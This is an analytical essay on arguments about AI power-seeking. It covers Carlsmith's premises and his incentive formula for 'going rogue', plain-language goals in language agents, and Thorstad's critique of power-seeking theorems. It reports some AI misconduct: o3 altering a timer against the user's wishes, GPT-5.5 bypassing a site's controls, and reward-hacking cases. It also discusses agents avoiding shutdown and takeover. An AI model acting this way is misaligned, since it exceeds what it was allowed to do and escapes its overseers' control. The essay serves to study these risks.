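Carlsmith's original probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5%. If evidence about agents made premises 1 and 2 certain and changed nothing else, the product would be 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Evidence about planning alone can't raise it that far, because those premises also require advanced capability and strategic awareness. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can control these systems' goals, and how people would respond if developers can't.

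### What planning lacks

An agent that plans has a reason to seek power only if it also has a broad world model, a long enough plan and an objective that extends beyond its task.

The world model has to include things like money, passwords and the people who can switch the system off. Carlsmith calls this strategic awareness and treats it as a separate requirement. Language models differ from AlphaGo here because they learn from text about nearly everything. Carlsmith remarked in 2021 that training on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its situation.

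The length of a plan is easy to confuse with how far into the future its objective extends. A coding agent could follow one plan for a week and have no goals beyond that week, while another system could take a single step today to achieve something next year. The 2021 definition requires neither long plans nor long-term objectives, so even a system that plans how to take one action can qualify. Statements of the risk argument often require more. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* attributes the inclination to seek power to AIs with long-term goals.

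### One job in two forms

Suppose a museum wants an agent to manage the backups of its digital archive. In the episodic form of the task, the curator tells the agent one evening to copy the day's new files to a second disk and check the copies. In the open-ended form, she tells it to make sure the museum never loses a file.

In the single-evening case, extra storage helps the agent only if the new files don't fit, and the agent has no use for the space once it has checked the copies. Switching the agent off at nine o'clock would leave the job unfinished, but switching it off at midnight, after it has finished, would not affect the job.

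Under the standing instruction, every later night counts too. If getting into a second server took the agent five hours and saved it ten minutes a night, doing so would waste time on a one-evening job, but the agent would recover the five hours after 30 nights. Control of the passwords would also help, because careless staff could no longer delete anything. The agent has a reason to prevent its shutdown if the curator plans to replace it with a worse program that would lose files, but the same objective gives it a reason to allow the shutdown if the replacement is better.

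Gaining a resource starts to make sense when the agent has enough time left for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks of acquiring it. Avoiding shutdown starts to make sense when the agent's objective is unfinished and nobody else would pursue it equally well. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where more computing power might help in principle but the agent has no time to get it by hacking. No fixed time limit is safe, though, because a more capable system can do more in ten minutes.

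Giving an agent a task with a clear end doesn't guarantee that its plan will be modest. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) recounts Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips. Because it is never quite sure of its count, it turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them. The essay finds it hard to imagine a current language model doing this, and evidence from agents suggests the opposite tendency, since they often submit work without checking it at all.

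Episodes can also be linked. The museum could start a new agent every night and let each one leave notes for the next. A note such as "get more storage before the exhibition" might then persist as an objective that nobody assigned, depending on how later agents treated the notes.

### Carlsmith's longer list

In his 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith divides the requirements more finely, into agency, motivation and incentive prerequisites for an AI to "go rogue". By this he means seeking power in harmful ways that its designers didn't intend.

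| Requirement | In the 2021 planning condition? | Present agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning: the AI can search for plans, choose among them and execute them | Yes | Yes, at least weakly |
| Planning-driven behaviour: planning produces the behaviour in this particular case | Yes, though not listed separately | Sometimes; habit may explain many routine repairs |
| Adequate execution coherence: the AI doesn't abandon or undermine the plan it chose | Partly; the definition requires execution but sets no standard | Often, over a day's work or more |
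| Consideration of rogue options: the search includes plans for seeking power | No | Unclear |
| Consequentialism: the AI cares at least a little about causing outcomes in the world | Partly; winning a board game is enough of an objective | Yes, at least weakly, within a task |
| Adequate time horizon: it cares about outcomes late enough for power to be of use | No | Unclear, and probably short in most jobs |
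| Incentives: going rogue is the better choice overall, given everything the AI wants | No | Unclear |

Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet four of the requirements on his new list in weak forms, and these are the four that overlap with the 2021 condition. The two he finds hard to judge, rogue options and time horizon, are new. Evidence that agents meet the 2021 condition therefore has almost no bearing on whether they meet these two.

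For the risk argument to hold, planning has to drive the power-seeking itself. Showing that an agent plans in some cases is not enough, because the same agent might plan its experiments but repair ordinary bugs by habit.

An agent that never considers rogue options might reject them if it did, or it might take them. Most employees have never thought about embezzling from their company and would reject the idea if they did. But a person with no conscience might not rob an elderly neighbour only because it hasn't occurred to him. Carlsmith finds the second kind of restraint more worrying to rely on, since it depends on the system continuing to make a mistake. Present agents consider some unauthorised options, as GPT-5.5 did when it bypassed the hotel site's buttons and o3 did when it altered the timer, though neither action was a bid for lasting power.

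In 2021 Carlsmith imagined a version of his electrical-grid system that plans strategically toward a bad objective but never considers seeking power. Training might produce such a system, because developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they can see. He suspected that such training would be hard to get right, because the system would have to keep overlooking a useful option that it could easily notice.

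### Would going rogue be worth it?

The incentive prerequisites compare the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative. Carlsmith names four things to weigh: how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants what power would bring (its ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (its inhibition), and how much it dislikes trying and failing. He doesn't assume that an AI calculates expected values, but arithmetic makes the comparison easier to follow. With a chance of success p, going rogue is worth it if

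p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. If her ambition is 100, her inhibition 30, her failure aversion 60 and her satisfaction with her job 20, the left side is 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 60 = 5. That is less than her satisfaction of 20, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success rose above about 62%. If her inhibition were 90, she wouldn't steal even if success were certain.

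Classic arguments about AI risk could skip most of this because they assumed a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and by many routes. The risk of failure then hardly counts against trying, and the AI can look for a route that its inhibitions don't cover, so even a small advantage from having power may be enough to motivate a takeover. Without that assumption the case is much less clear, and Carlsmith concedes that he left this step too vague in his earlier work, including the 2021 report.

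If a present agent attempted a takeover, its chance of success would presumably be close to zero. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* excludes such attempts by assuming that the AI sees a realistic chance of success. The chance of getting away with something small, such as using a server without permission, could be quite high. Whether an agent does it would then depend mostly on its inhibitions, and knowing that the agent plans wouldn't help predict what it does.

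### Goals in plain English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents can plan and still be comparatively safe. Their main example was a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on a language model. One of them, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day winning people over. By evening, the whole town was discussing his chances.

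Older systems had to learn their objectives from reward, which often went wrong. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Another system, trained to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys when it had more than enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that people can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, or explain what the keys are for. A language agent also stores its plans as readable text, so people could detect and stop a plan to seek power.

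They calculate how plain-language goals might change Carlsmith's estimate. His probabilities for premises 3 to 6 multiply to about 10%, assuming powerful AI arrives. If plain-language goals reduce the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 to a tenth of his figures and halve that of premise 4, the result is about 0.05%. If they instead halve the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 and reduce that of premise 4 by a quarter, the result is 1.9%.

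The tenfold cuts seem too large when combined. Premise 5 assumes that premises 3 and 4 are true, so it concerns a world where these systems proved hard to control despite having plain-language goals. A likely reason would be that the text didn't govern what the agents did, and reading it would then be a much less reliable way to catch them.

A more basic reply, in Carlsmith's 2021 report, is that an English sentence is another imperfect proxy for what people want, and that a system may understand it perfectly and still not pursue it. He imagines training a sophisticated system to get bananas. It could learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever that brought bananas, while caring only about bananas. In a milder example, o3 altered the timer, though it could tell METR afterwards that the user hadn't wanted this.

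Agents have also changed since 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered the worry that the underlying model might have its own goals by saying that nobody tells the model its output controls an agent. That is no longer true, since developers now train models inside scaffolds and list the available tools in the prompt. AI Frontiers adds that rewarding models for checked results is closer to how AlphaZero was trained than to imitation, so it may move models away from the human-like goals they picked up from text.

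The argument still has some force. Clearly worded instructions nearly eliminated goal drift in newer models, and an agent that works for hours probably still has to put much of its planning into text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a mining submersible, out of contact with its owners, that discovers an unknown intelligent species on the seabed. They admit that a language agent might keep mining, but reply that a human might too, and that the agent's reasons would at least be readable. In response to a critic, Kirk-Giannini stresses that the claim covers only loss of control, not deliberate misuse of AI.

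### Counting the ways to stay switched on

Thorstad's objection applies whatever form an agent's goals take. He argues that the power-seeking argument needs a claim he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which is that agents are likely to pursue something so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. This is stronger than the claim that power is useful to agents, or that they will pursue it. Human behavior shows that wanting something rarely leads to such extremes, since most people want a salary but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

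Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. In the best-known result, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can either shut down permanently or stay on and reach other states. They swap the rewards among the states, including shutdown, and count how many arrangements favour each choice. In a simple case, an agent that stays on can settle in any of 99 states, and every state has a different reward. Shutdown is then the best choice in only one arrangement in 100.

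Thorstad shows how odd this reasoning is by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it might count sheep. If Dreamland has 900 states, about 90% of the arrangements favour going there. By this reasoning, engineers could remove the danger just by adding more harmless states to Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

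He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging their rewards. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would have them rob an old lady instead of helping her across the road, but they help her because their upbringing shaped their values, as training shapes an agent's. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that such models describe a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp any reason not to.

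These objections seem decisive against using the theorem to predict what trained agents will do. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because it rests on the usefulness of power and not on counting rewards. Premise 4 also requires only that some deployed systems seek power, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. Carlsmith observes that most people will never try to build a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. People's restraint may partly reflect how hard power is to get.

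Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank is an example of what Carlsmith now calls inhibition, so the two philosophers disagree less than they appear to. They differ over how much inhibition AI systems will acquire through training. To support his view, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do when it has tools and a reward to gain.

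### Is planning too useful to leave out?

The spread of agents may support Carlsmith's claim that people would have strong incentives to build planners. In 2021 he also took seriously the possibility that a whole economy could run on specialised systems that don't plan, since tasks such as translating text or classifying proteins don't require planning. He said this would be a substantial source of comfort. Developers have since built general agents, and companies now give them jobs that would take a person hours or days.

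This is good evidence of demand for systems that act, but weaker evidence of demand for planning, because systems can often succeed by trial and error when feedback is quick. Another of Carlsmith's reasons, that planners might be the cheapest systems to build even for buyers who don't need them, has held up better. If flammable wood were the only cheap material for tables, people would make flammable tables even if they didn't want them to burn. Developers now train one general model on many kinds of tasks, so a customer who only wants routine bug fixes gets the same model as one who wants a research project.

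So far, the demand is mostly for agents that do short, separate tasks. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about the unlimited future, and thinks many useful tasks are too short for a large-scale grab for resources to help. His exceptions include helping a company grow over five years and managing someone's retirement savings. People can split such work into shorter assignments and decide what comes next, as the leading AI companies still do with their research. Competition could eventually push people out of that role, as he expected in 2021. The popularity of agents would support much more of his argument if companies began putting them in charge of five-year goals without anyone approving the intermediate steps.
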